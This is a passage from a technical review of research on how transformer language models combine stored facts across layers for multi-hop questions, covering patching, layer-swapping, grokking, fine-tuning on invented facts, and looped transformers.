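The patching experiments used 30 stories for each combination of model and length, or fewer when not enough qualified. A story qualified if the change altered the model's answer, even if both answers were wrong. The results therefore show how information moves, but not that the model solved the chain step by step.

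### What fine-tuning changed

The effects were clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version they updated all the weights, and in the other they used a method called LoRA to make small changes to the attention weights only. Both versions used more layers for longer chains when measured by patching, but only the fully fine-tuned models reached the answer in later layers for harder stories when measured by the logit lens.

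After full fine-tuning, the models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers for ten hops has no layers left for an eleventh. The LoRA models handled the longer stories without losing accuracy, but they reached their answers at about the same depth for every length.

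That is hard to reconcile with one stage per hop. The smallest fine-tuned models have 12 layers, and they also learned stories of up to ten hops. But family relations don't require ten successive steps. Neighboring relations can merge in pairs, as "the mother of the mother of" becomes "the grandmother of", so ten relations reduce to one in four rounds. Sibling relations usually leave the answer unchanged, and the longest stories contain more of them.

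The order in which the models combined the relations also varied with training. Most of the pretrained models finished bringing in the story's last relation after the others. The fully fine-tuned models roughly reversed this, bringing in the last relation first and the first relation last. When a task's steps can be combined in any order, as they can here, training can evidently lead to different orders. This doesn't show that the two look-ups in the *Imagine* question could be reversed, because the name "John Lennon" isn't in the prompt.

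### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. The depth score combines effects over several answer tokens, while Curth and colleagues looked at the single token where the model has to commit to an answer. They suggest that averaging over many tokens is one reason Hu and colleagues found no effect of difficulty. When Curth and colleagues applied two of the older measures of layer contributions to their own family stories, they found only small and inconsistent differences between short and long chains in pretrained models. So the choice of measure largely determines whether longer chains seem to use more depth, even on the same stories and models.

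The tasks also differ. MQuAKE questions require facts stored in the weights, and a third or fourth hop can use higher layers only if those layers can supply the fact. The family stories state every relation in the prompt, so the model needs only a small set of rules for combining them. A model could therefore use extra layers for longer family stories and still be unable to look up Lennon's spouse in those layers. MQuAKE questions also have at most four hops, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

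Neither study settles whether the second hop occupies higher layers than the first when a model reasons over stored facts. The flat depth score is weak evidence against long chains, and the family stories are modest evidence that some large models use depth flexibly when they don't have to retrieve anything.

### Swapping neighboring layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested order more directly by changing it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighboring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy on ordinary text. The main exceptions were at the ends of the stack, where disturbing the first layer or, in Pythia, swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than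 deleting one.

A little algebra shows what a harmless swap means. Let $g_i(x)$ be what layer $i$ adds to the vector $x$. The results of the two orders are

$$i \text{ first: } x + g_i(x) + g_j\left(x + g_i(x)\right)$$

$$j \text{ first: } x + g_j(x) + g_i\left(x + g_j(x)\right)$$

If neither layer's contribution depends on what the other adds, both expressions reduce to $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$, and the order makes no difference. So if swapping two neighboring layers does little harm, that suggests they make little use of each other's output.

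Swapping neighboring layers reveals very little about whether the order of layers further apart matters. Suppose a model identifies Lennon in layers 9 to 12 and finds Ono in layers 16 to 20. No single swap of neighbors, such as 10 with 11 or 17 with 18, would put a layer from the second hop below one from the first. Moving layer 20 below layer 12 would take eight such swaps.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured how quickly the tolerance disappears with distance. One test exchanged two layers of Qwen3-8B, and another overwrote one layer with a copy of the other. Both tests measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Exchanging direct neighbors changed them about half as much as overwriting did, but exchanging layers three apart changed them about as much as overwriting. The same trend appeared in small models that Garcia trained from scratch. Three layers is a short distance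 in a 36-layer model, so the claim that the order of layers hardly matters holds, at most, for close neighbors.

Lad and colleagues also warn that averages over many tokens can hide effects on particular kinds of token. Very few tokens in ordinary text require a model to chain two stored facts, so a layer swap could ruin every two-hop answer and barely change overall accuracy.

### Reversing and shuffling the middle layers

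In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes, mainly to the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They left the first and last few layers in place and ran the middle ones in reverse order, in random order, or side by side on the same input. They also tried skipping the middle layers or replacing them all with copies of the center layer.

Performance fell gradually as Sun and colleagues disturbed more layers. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the center one did by far the most harm, so the middle layers don't all do the same thing. Reversing or shuffling layers did less harm than skipping them, which suggests that layers can still contribute something useful out of order. Random orders did better than complete reversal, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a random order keeps some layers in their original sequence, while reversal keeps none.

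Reversal may also do more harm than shuffling because it moves the layers farther. Reversing 16 layers moves each one by eight places on average, while shuffling moves each by only about five, so the inputs to each layer in a reversed model may be less like those it was trained on. Shuffling did more harm in models for tables of data, which aren't language models. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports that their average accuracy over 60 data sets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 after shuffling and to 0.682 after reversal.

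Reversing layers, skipping them and running them side by side hurt performance most on math word problems and the science questions in the ARC benchmark, and less on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. In one math problem, the model with side-by-side layers set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, writing that three items at $16.50 cost $50.50 instead of $49.50. Sun and colleagues take the difference between tasks as a sign that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single pass. Pythia 6.9B was less robust than Llama 2, especially to changes in layer order.

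Accuracy on math problems would fall more even if each forward pass were equally robust, because errors compound over a long written solution, as they do over hops. If a disturbance gives each token an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-token solution that needs every token right will be correct only 37 percent of the time.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) eliminated this difference by testing only the first token of the answer. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and removed one layer at a time. Removing certain layers near the middle sharply reduced accuracy, so the damage occurs within a single pass. When models wrote out full answers, removing a single layer could also sharply reduce math and coding performance, while summarization stayed largely stable. *Demystifying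 the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that math accuracy depended heavily on middle and deep layers.

Removing a layer takes away its function as well as changing the sequence. A model may fail at "(7 + 5) - 6" because it has lost a layer that adds numbers, regardless of the order of the remaining layers. Shuffling keeps all the layers but gives them inputs unlike those they received in training. A better test would reorder the layers, then ask the same reordered model both single-hop questions and the combined two-hop question. If it still answered the single-hop questions correctly but failed the combined one, the order of the layers would matter for combining the two hops.

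## Training experiments on where facts are stored and in what form

A test of layer order works best when researchers know which layers hold each fact, and in a large pretrained model they usually don't. They also can't rule out that "*Imagine*" and "Yoko Ono" appeared in the same paragraph of the training data. Training a model on invented facts avoids both problems. Suppose a model learns that Russ is married to Hay and, from a separate document, that Hay was born in a town called Showing. If no document links Russ to Showing, and the model reliably answers questions like "Where was Russ's spouse born?", it must be combining facts. Researchers can also choose which facts the model is trained to combine, and even which layers learn each fact.

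Most of these models are small and trained only on formulaic sentences. They are good evidence of what a transformer can learn, but weaker evidence of what a commercial model has learned.

### A chain that forms late in training

For *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues invented 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities picked at random, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained an 8-layer transformer on each fact individually and on two-hop questions built from 95 percent of the facts, called practiced facts here. The other 5 percent, the unpracticed facts, never appeared in a two-hop question.

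Each question consisted of three tokens: the starting entity, the first relation and the second relation. One run had 7.2 two-hop training questions for every practiced fact. After about 14,000 steps, the model got over 99 percent of its training questions right, but until then it had never got more than 9.2 percent of new questions about practiced facts right. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, the model answered nearly all the new questions too. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

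To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers replaced the layer 5 output at the position of the first relation with the corresponding output from a question with a different first relation. This had very little effect on the answer at the start of the delay but a large effect by the end. In the finished model, layers 1 to 5 find the bridge entity at that position, and the layers above combine it with the second relation to find the answer.

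Yet the logit lens could decode the bridge entity at that position throughout the delay. For a long stretch of training, the model had a decodable bridge entity in a middle layer and the right answer at the top, but made little use of the bridge entity to find the answer. This is why finding the bridge entity in an earlier layer than the answer is weak evidence that the model used one to reach the other.

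Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Let $F$ be the number of practiced facts and $\phi$ the number of two-hop training questions per fact. Memorizing takes $F + \phi F$ entries. A chain needs the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those that serve as second hops:

$$N_{\text{memorize}} = (1 + \phi)F, \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \leq 2F$$

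With $\phi = 7.2$, that is $8.2F$ entries compared with at most $2F$. Training included weight decay, which pushes the weights to be small and so favors the solution with fewer entries. Stronger weight decay made the chain appear sooner, as this explanation predicts, and so did a higher ratio. At $\phi = 18$, the model answered 96.7 percent of the new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training questions. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not make the chain appear sooner.

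The model therefore first learned to answer its training questions correctly without using the bridge entity. Training later replaced this solution with a two-stage one, which suggests that training tends to produce this order when there are many combinations of facts. The order wasn't necessary for questions the model had memorized.

### Facts the model never practiced combining

The model failed completely on chains of unpracticed facts, where memorizing can't help. Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps and saw no sign of improvement. Larger models learned faster but failed in the same way.

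The model failed at the second hop. After layer 5, the hidden states encoded the correct bridge entity and second relation, just as they did for practiced facts. But training had not pushed the model to store a second copy of an unpracticed fact in the upper layers, so the only copy was in the lower layers, which had already run by the time the bridge entity was available.

This is almost exactly the situation in the "too late" argument. It is better evidence for that argument than the late bridge entities in pretrained models, because the researchers controlled which facts the model had to use as second hops.

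### Comparison questions as a control

The same study trained models to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is older. The 1,000 entities had 20 attributes each, and every attribute had one of 20 values. The models again had to train long after they had fit their training questions, but this time they also learned to compare entities using facts that no training question had used.

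Layers 1 to 5 retrieved both ages in parallel, each at its own entity's position, and the upper layers compared them. Neither look-up depended on the other's result, so one copy of each fact in the lower layers was enough.

This is a fairly good control for serial dependency, because both tasks require two stored facts and both models had the same design. The contrast rules out the explanation that a transformer can't combine facts it has never combined before.

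The comparison control doesn't completely isolate dependency, though. A comparison ends by applying a rule to two of 20 familiar values, while a chain ends by retrieving a particular fact. The steps of a comparison are also ordered, since the model must retrieve both ages before it can compare them, but a comparison has no second look-up that depends on the result of the first. If Wang and colleagues are right about storage, a model should also succeed when the second step is a rule, as in "Is the age of Anna's mother an even number?", even though that step depends on the first. The control supports a claim about where facts have to be, but it doesn't show that transformers fail whenever one step depends on another.

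### Three and four hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the approach to longer chains. They trained a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In the larger of their two data sets, 500 people are divided into five levels of 100, and each of 20 relations links a person to someone in the next level. All the questions start from the bottom level.

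The table shows the smallest tested number of training questions that gave at least 80 percent accuracy on new questions. For two hops, only one number was tested.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

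With half as many four-hop training questions, accuracy was only 6.3 percent. In the smaller data set, with 250 people and 10 relations, the amounts rose by factors of 5 and 20 instead of 10 and 100.

These tests combine practiced facts in new ways. Each second-hop fact appears on average in about ten of the 20,000 two-hop training questions, so the results don't contradict the failure on unpracticed facts.

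Yao and colleagues conclude that the steep rise comes mainly from the number of possible relation sequences, rather than the number of facts in a chain. When they allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, the model learned four hops from just 20,000 questions. But fixing the first two relations also lets a model merge them into one by storing the two-hop result for each of the 100 starting people. Some of the four-hop questions may therefore have required only three hops.

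The order of the training questions also matters. A model trained first on two-hop questions, with longer ones added in stages, reached perfect accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones. Training on four-hop questions alone required 2 million, about nine times as many in total. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only a little.

### One hop after another

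Yao and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to recognize entities from the hidden states of the model that had learned four hops. The probes detected all the bridge entities at the last position of the prompt and at no other position after the name. The model therefore worked through the whole chain at a single position, across successive layers.

To see which layers used which entity, they replaced the hidden state at that position with one from another question whose entities differed at only one hop. Changing the first-hop entity had its largest effect at layer 1 and little effect at higher layers. Changing the second-hop entity mainly had an effect at layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered at still higher layers.

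This is stronger evidence of order than readings of hidden states, because each entity affected the answer for only a few layers, and the model apparently did not use it after that. In principle, the model could also have merged the relations before it read "Jennifer", but with 20 relations it would have had to store 160,000 four-relation sequences.

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues tested models with 2 to 5 layers on the smaller data set, using amounts of training data that were enough for the 12-layer model to reach at least 96 percent.

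| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A model needed one more layer than the number of hops to score above 90 percent. This closely fits the idea of one look-up per layer. Yao and colleagues also prove that, under a restriction on attention, the number of layers required in the worst case grows with the number of hops.

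The experiment, presented as preliminary, doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Removing layers also removes parameters, and all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the shallow ones may have been too small or learned too slowly. A shallow but wide model would have been a useful comparison. The bottom left figure is also odd, because a two-layer model got a quarter of the four-hop questions right, while guessing among the 50 possible answers would give 2 percent. The model can't have done four successive look-ups at one per layer, so it must have memorized the answers or narrowed them down in some other way.

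### Putting the facts in the right layers

If the "too late" argument is right, storing the first fact in lower layers and the second in higher ones should help. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, using Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model with 32 layers.

One experiment used 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. It fine-tuned models on 30 paraphrases of every fact. For 450 triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning steps. The other 243 triplets formed the test set.

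In the basic version of the experiment, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. The two open models, Llama and Qwen, assigned the right answer no more probability than a random answer from the test set.

Balesni and colleagues point out that retrieving the first fact too late shouldn't by itself cause such a complete failure. If each fact were stored at a random layer, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50 percent. But fine-tuning may put all the facts in the same few middle layers, in which case nearly every chain could fail.

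So they trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then all layers on two-hop questions, and went through the three stages twice. This should have made Hay available around layer 12, before the layers that store Hay's birthplace. Accuracy without written steps stayed near chance, although the model's predictions improved slightly.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the "too late" argument, in which the storage order of the facts is the only obstacle. It doesn't refute the location premise, which only requires that *some* layers can't retrieve the second fact. The intervention also might not have worked as intended. It controlled which layers' weights changed, but not the layer at which "Hay" became available. A change in layer 8 might produce a signal that the frozen layers above turn into "Hay" only at layer 25. The last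 stage updated every layer and could have moved the facts again. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts.

A second intervention gives some support to the first of these doubts. Balesni and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not the test questions, so in new questions Hay may not have been available by layer 10.

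### When a fine-tuned model did combine facts

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and relied on what the model had already learned about Scala. Across 17 such data sets, the model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without written steps, clearly above chance. Because Nadia is fictional, the model couldn't have learned the combined answers from existing text.

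At least for some questions, the model can therefore retrieve the bridge entity from an invented first fact early enough, and in a usable form, for the second look-up. When both facts are invented, the second look-up is thus more likely to be the weak point. Natural facts may be easier to use in the second look-up because the model has read them in many contexts. It may store copies of them at several depths, or it may have practiced using them as second hops. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

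Ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee much practice at two-hop reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), latent two-hop reasoning about birth years began to emerge only in the largest models tested, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion tokens.

Putting two invented facts in the same document also helped. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this makes Russ directly predictive of Showing, in which case the model may have learned a one-step association instead of a chain. When facts about ten other triplets separated the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the model still assigned the right answers higher probability than random ones. Putting both facts in the prompt worked too, but there the model can read them through attention and doesn't have to recall them from its weights.

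They propose that the failures come from a mismatch between the model's internal states when it writes a name and when it reads one. When the model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", it learns to produce a state that makes it *write* "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from the state that arises when it *reads* "Hay". The two states may differ so much that the result of the first look-up doesn't trigger the second.

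### Upper layers that only pass on answers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* combines both ideas. Zili Zhang and colleagues used the same design as Wang and colleagues, with 8 layers, 2,000 entities and 7.2 two-hop questions per practiced fact, but split the test questions into four groups. Test-II contains new combinations of two practiced facts. In Test-OI only the first fact is unpracticed, in Test-IO only the second, and in Test-OO both are.

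The model could use an unpracticed fact as the first hop but not as the second. It learned Test-II, where both facts were practiced, perfectly, and later got over 80 percent of Test-OI right, where only the first fact was unpracticed. It stayed near zero on Test-IO and Test-OO, where the second fact was unpracticed.

They had found the state representing the bridge entity at layer 5. To check whether the model represented an entity in the same way wherever it came from, they replaced this state with one for the same entity, taken from a different single fact. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. States from practiced facts became interchangeable first, as accuracy on Test-II rose. States from unpracticed facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. The first hop was evidently now producing a consistent representation of each entity.

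The upper layers processed the two kinds of question differently. When Zili Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the bridge entity's position in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Blocking attention to the subject in those layers made little difference on single-fact questions. A linear map from the state at layer 5 also predicted the final state almost perfectly for single-fact questions, but much less well for two-hop questions.

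When the model recalls the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, it retrieves Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. Training on this fact alone never gets those layers to retrieve Showing from Hay, which they must do to answer a two-hop question about Russ.

### Two remedies

The researchers first tried training the upper layers directly. They collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from two-hop training questions, paired them to represent each unpracticed fact, and fed the pairs into layer 6, training layers 6 to 8 to give the right answer. This training took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million originally, and used no new two-hop questions. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO improved substantially.

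The other remedy was weight sharing. Layers 5 to 8 used the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so the upper half could look up any fact the lower half could. Zili Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-style and Llama-style models, on the invented facts and on facts about people from Wikidata. In the Wikidata questions, they capped how often any pair of relations could lead to the same answer, which limits what a model can gain by guessing from the relations.

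| Model and facts | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, separate weights, invented | about 100% | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-style, shared weights, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, shared weights, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, shared weights, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, shared weights, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

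An appendix gives lower figures for the shared model, 80 percent on Test-OI and 60 percent on Test-OO, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gain on unpracticed second facts is far larger than the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues had also found that weight sharing lets a model combine unpracticed facts, though the model learned to do this much more slowly than it learned new combinations of practiced facts.

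Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. Zili Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's state at layer 5, when the model answered a two-hop question, with its state at layer 1, when the model read it in a single fact. The cosine similarity was about 0 with separate weights, meaning the two states were unrelated, and 0.81 with shared weights.

Both remedies therefore let the upper layers retrieve unpracticed facts, which would help if the bridge entity is resolved too late for the lower layers to use it. But they also match the form of the bridge entity to one the upper layers can use, so their success can't show which change mattered.

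One variation kept separate weights but also trained the upper four layers on every individual fact, with the entity and relation fed in as raw token vectors. Test-IO rose to nearly 100 percent. The upper layers had learned the facts from token vectors rather than bridge states, so the model must have learned to align the two during two-hop training. In this setting, then, Test-IO seems to have been low mainly because the upper layers had not stored the necessary facts. But Test-OO reached only about 4 percent, and Test-OI fell to about 6 percent. The upper layers already store the facts they need for these questions, so the problem must lie in what they receive when the first fact has not been practiced in two-hop questions.

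### Changing the examples instead of the layers

An ordinary transformer can also learn to combine unpracticed facts without shared weights. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the 8-layer design but also showed the model each single fact in an extra format, where a meaningless placeholder token moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation has in a two-hop question. In a world of 200 entities, the model eventually answered all the questions about unpracticed facts correctly. Without the extra format, its accuracy on them had stayed near zero.

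Position alone was not enough. The model still failed when only the unpracticed facts appeared in the new format. It succeeded when practiced facts shared the format and it also trained on two-hop questions about those practiced facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practiced facts act as a link, so that the model learns to process both groups the same way. The format doesn't force facts into the upper layers, since the lower layers could also answer these examples. It is unclear whether the facts moved up or the bridge entity changed its form, but the earlier failures can't be due to a fixed limit of the architecture.

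*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added still simpler examples that map each bridge entity to itself, in effect teaching that John Lennon is John Lennon. With these examples, models could answer two-hop questions about unpracticed facts, but they apparently used a shortcut from the subject to the answer.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that this can work in a simplified setting. The identity examples make the representation of the first entity resemble that of the bridge entity, so the mapping learned for the bridge entity also works on the first. For example, if the model represents *Imagine* much as it represents Lennon, it can go directly from the song to Ono, because the song's representation already includes the first hop. Without the identity examples, the two representations stay nearly unrelated and the model fails.

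For very simple tasks, this works without a separate first stage, even on questions the model never practiced. It probably doesn't extend far beyond such tasks. A song, for example, has a performer, a year and a record label, and its representation can't closely resemble all three at once. Venuto and Venuto found that identity examples didn't help in their more complex world when the model had no two-hop practice.

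### Lateness against mismatch

The lateness and mismatch explanations both place the failure in the second look-up. Under mismatch, a later layer could still retrieve the second fact, but it can't use the bridge entity in the form it receives. Writing the bridge entity down solves both problems, so the success of chain of thought doesn't show which explanation is right. Other changes are more useful for telling them apart.

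| Change | If lateness is the cause | If mismatch is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train higher layers on the second fact | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low | Near chance in Llama 3 8B |
| Run the same layers twice, with little two-hop practice | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low | At most 1.2% |
| As above, but pass on the bridge entity as a token vector | No further gain | Accuracy rises | 98–100% at its peak |
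| Teach the upper layers all single facts, with much two-hop practice | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises only if practice changes the form | Nearly 100% on Test-IO |

The two middle rows come from *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). Zhang and Chen gave a model two passes through the same four layers, so it could retrieve any fact in the second pass that it could retrieve in the first. They used two separate groups of 500 entities and included only one group in the two-hop training questions. The plain looped model failed on the other group.

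They then built a model, Baton, that converts its prediction after the first pass back into a token vector, which the second pass can use. In the most stable version, accuracy on the unpracticed group reached 98 to 100 percent. For the decisive test, Zhang and Chen skipped the conversion and passed on the hidden state behind the prediction, rescaled to the usual length of a token vector. Accuracy on the unpracticed group stayed at 3 percent or less, even though that hidden state still predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9 percent of the questions. The model still correctly answered 92 to 94 percent of new questions about the practiced group.

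The correct bridge entity was present at the same point in the computation, the second pass had access to the same facts, and only the form differed. This is the clearest evidence that a mismatch in form can cause failure even when the bridge entity arrives in time.

Mismatch can't be assumed to explain two-hop failures in general, because training can remove it. Zhang and Chen used only two or four two-hop questions per fact. Wang and colleagues' weight-sharing model learned to use bridge entities that arrived as hidden states when trained on 12.6 questions per fact, and Zili Zhang and colleagues' model did so with 7.2. Balesni and colleagues' attempt to fix the storage order failed, but they used only one two-hop question for every two single facts and acknowledge that this may have been too little. The main obstacle may therefore be mismatch when a model has had little practice combining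 facts, and missing storage once practice has aligned the forms. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

Some failures fit neither account. Most of these small models are trained to predict only the answer, whereas a language model is trained to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained the same version of Baton on every token, its average accuracy on the unpracticed group peaked at 78 percent and then fell to 49 percent. It could still recall all the single facts, and in most cases it found the right bridge entity. Inserting the correct token vector by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The model had the bridge entity early enough and in the right form, and it could access the second fact, but it was losing the ability to combine them.

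## Looped transformers, which use the same layers more than once

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times in a single forward pass, and the output of each run becomes the input of the next. If $f$ is the block and $h^{(r)}$ stands for the vectors at all positions after $r$ loops, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = f\left(h^{(r)}\right)$$

A four-layer block that runs eight times gives 32 layers of processing with the weights of only four. Researchers call this total the effective depth. The weight-sharing remedy in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* was a loop that ran four layers twice.

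Suppose that only layer 2 of a four-layer block can look up spouses, and that the block doesn't identify John Lennon until layer 4. In a single pass, he appears too late. In the second loop, layer 2 runs again as the sixth step, and this time it receives Lennon. More generally, let the block have $k$ layers and run $R$ times, let $m$ be the highest layer in it that can retrieve the second fact, and let $b$ be the step at which the bridge entity becomes available. The last chance to retrieve the fact is step $m + (R-1)k$, so the bridge entity comes too late only if

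$$b \geq m + (R-1)k$$

With one loop, this is the condition for an ordinary stack. In the example, two loops move the last chance from step 2 to step 6. The loop only makes the same weights available again, and no step reads the result of a later step.

In an ordinary transformer, a layer's number determines both how many steps have run and which weights come next. If a 32-layer model fails because Lennon appears too late, at layer 26, it may have too few steps left, or the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. An extra loop adds steps without adding weights, while an unlooped model of the same effective depth has the same number of steps but uses different weights at each one. If the hops happened in order only because training stored first-hop facts in lower layers and second-hop facts in higher ones, a looped model would not have to keep that order, because all the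 facts are available in every loop.

### Two hops with unpracticed facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a four-layer block on as many invented entities and facts as Wang and colleagues had used, and likewise kept 5 percent of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. With one loop, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to combine these held-out facts. With two loops, it learned to combine some of them, and its accuracy leveled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data. With four loops, its accuracy leveled off after about 2,000 passes.

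Depth alone did not produce the improvement. An ordinary eight-layer model, which has the same effective depth as two loops, still failed on every question about unpracticed facts. Its bridge entity became decodable at around layer 5 for practiced facts but only at layer 7 or later for unpracticed ones, which left at most one layer for the second hop. Wang and colleagues had traced the same failure to facts missing from the upper layers, not to the bridge entity appearing late. Evidently either problem can make an eight-layer model fail, and looping can help with both.

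Looping doesn't always help much. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a block twice and got 71.1 percent accuracy on new combinations of practiced facts but only 8.3 percent on unpracticed ones. After the first loop, the model's output step, applied to the hidden state, gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both groups. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of that hidden state with the entity's token vector, without retraining, accuracy in both groups rose to nearly 100 percent. The first loop had produced the bridge entity in time, but in a form that suited the next loop poorly. Zhang and Chen found the same obstacle with their Baton model.

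More practice may explain why Kohli and colleagues did better with a plain loop than Fu and colleagues did in *DiscoLoop*. Kohli and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions per practiced fact, while *DiscoLoop* used two. *DiscoLoop* also set a harder test, with a separate group of unpracticed entities as large as the practiced group.

Early in training, the looped model answered every two-hop training question correctly after the first loop alone, but it failed on new questions. By the end, it answered only 8.8 percent of the training questions correctly after the first loop and needed the second loop for the rest. Like the model that Wang and colleagues trained, it first memorized the combinations and later switched to working through the two hops in sequence.

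### Longer chains with more loops

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on increasingly long chains, adding a hop whenever accuracy on the current length reached 95 percent. Models trained with seven or eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. A model whose number of loops varied at random between two and eight during training learned chains of up to 22. The first few hops were by far the hardest. The model with a varying number of loops needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn four hops, but few additional steps to reach 19, which suggests that it had learned a reusable procedure.

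No model did well on chains longer than those in training if it ran for its usual number of loops. With extra loops, the model trained with six loops solved up to 17 hops, and the one trained with eight solved up to 24. These two had also learned chains of different lengths, so Kohli and colleagues trained all the models on at most 12 hops and compared them again:

- The six-loop model reached 14 hops.
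- The eight-loop model reached 19.
- The model with a varying number of loops also reached 19.

Extra loops helped only in models trained with more than four loops. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth, and could not handle chains longer than those in training.

A looped model doesn't automatically stop once it has the answer, and too many loops made the answers worse. The right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer grew for several loops and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains. The lead shrank more slowly in the model trained with a varying number of loops. The results also depended on how the weights were initialized. With a standard method instead of the one Kohli and colleagues chose, five runs of the same model behaved very differently from one another, and one gained nothing from extra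 loops.

In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to solve 80-hop questions. When Kohli and colleagues replaced hidden states one at a time on a 60-hop question, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. Different entities in that data set could lead to the same next entity, so chains from different starting points could merge. The final relations therefore often determined the answer, and the model had answered correctly while skipping most of the stages. For the experiments above, Kohli and colleagues made every relation a permutation, in which no two entities lead to the same one, so that the starting point always matters.

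### Which entity appears when

In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined two of the models that Kohli and colleagues had released. They trained a separate probe for each hop at every layer of every loop. The bridge entities became decodable in the order they appear in the chain, even though training had rewarded only the final answer and every loop had the same stored facts.

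Both models have a four-layer block, so the loop at which accuracy reaches 80 percent gives the number of layers used:

| Chain | Trained with six loops | Trained with two to eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hops | Loop 4: 16 layers, 2.7 per hop | Loop 2: 8 layers, 1.3 per hop |
| 12 hops | Loop 6: 24 layers, 2.0 per hop | Loop 5: 20 layers, 1.7 per hop |

These are upper estimates, because the researchers measured accuracy only at the end of each loop. Most of the difference between the columns probably comes from training, since the second model was trained on chains of up to 22 hops and the first on chains of up to only 13. When Massoli and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on chains of up to 13 hops, they never differed by more than one loop.

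A model that makes 12 hops in five or six loops must make two or more hops in a single run of the block. Unless it merges neighboring relations, it must be able to look up facts in at least two of its four layers. Looping therefore reduces the need for extra copies of a fact but may not remove it. The 12 hops also have to share four layers, so they can't each have their own.

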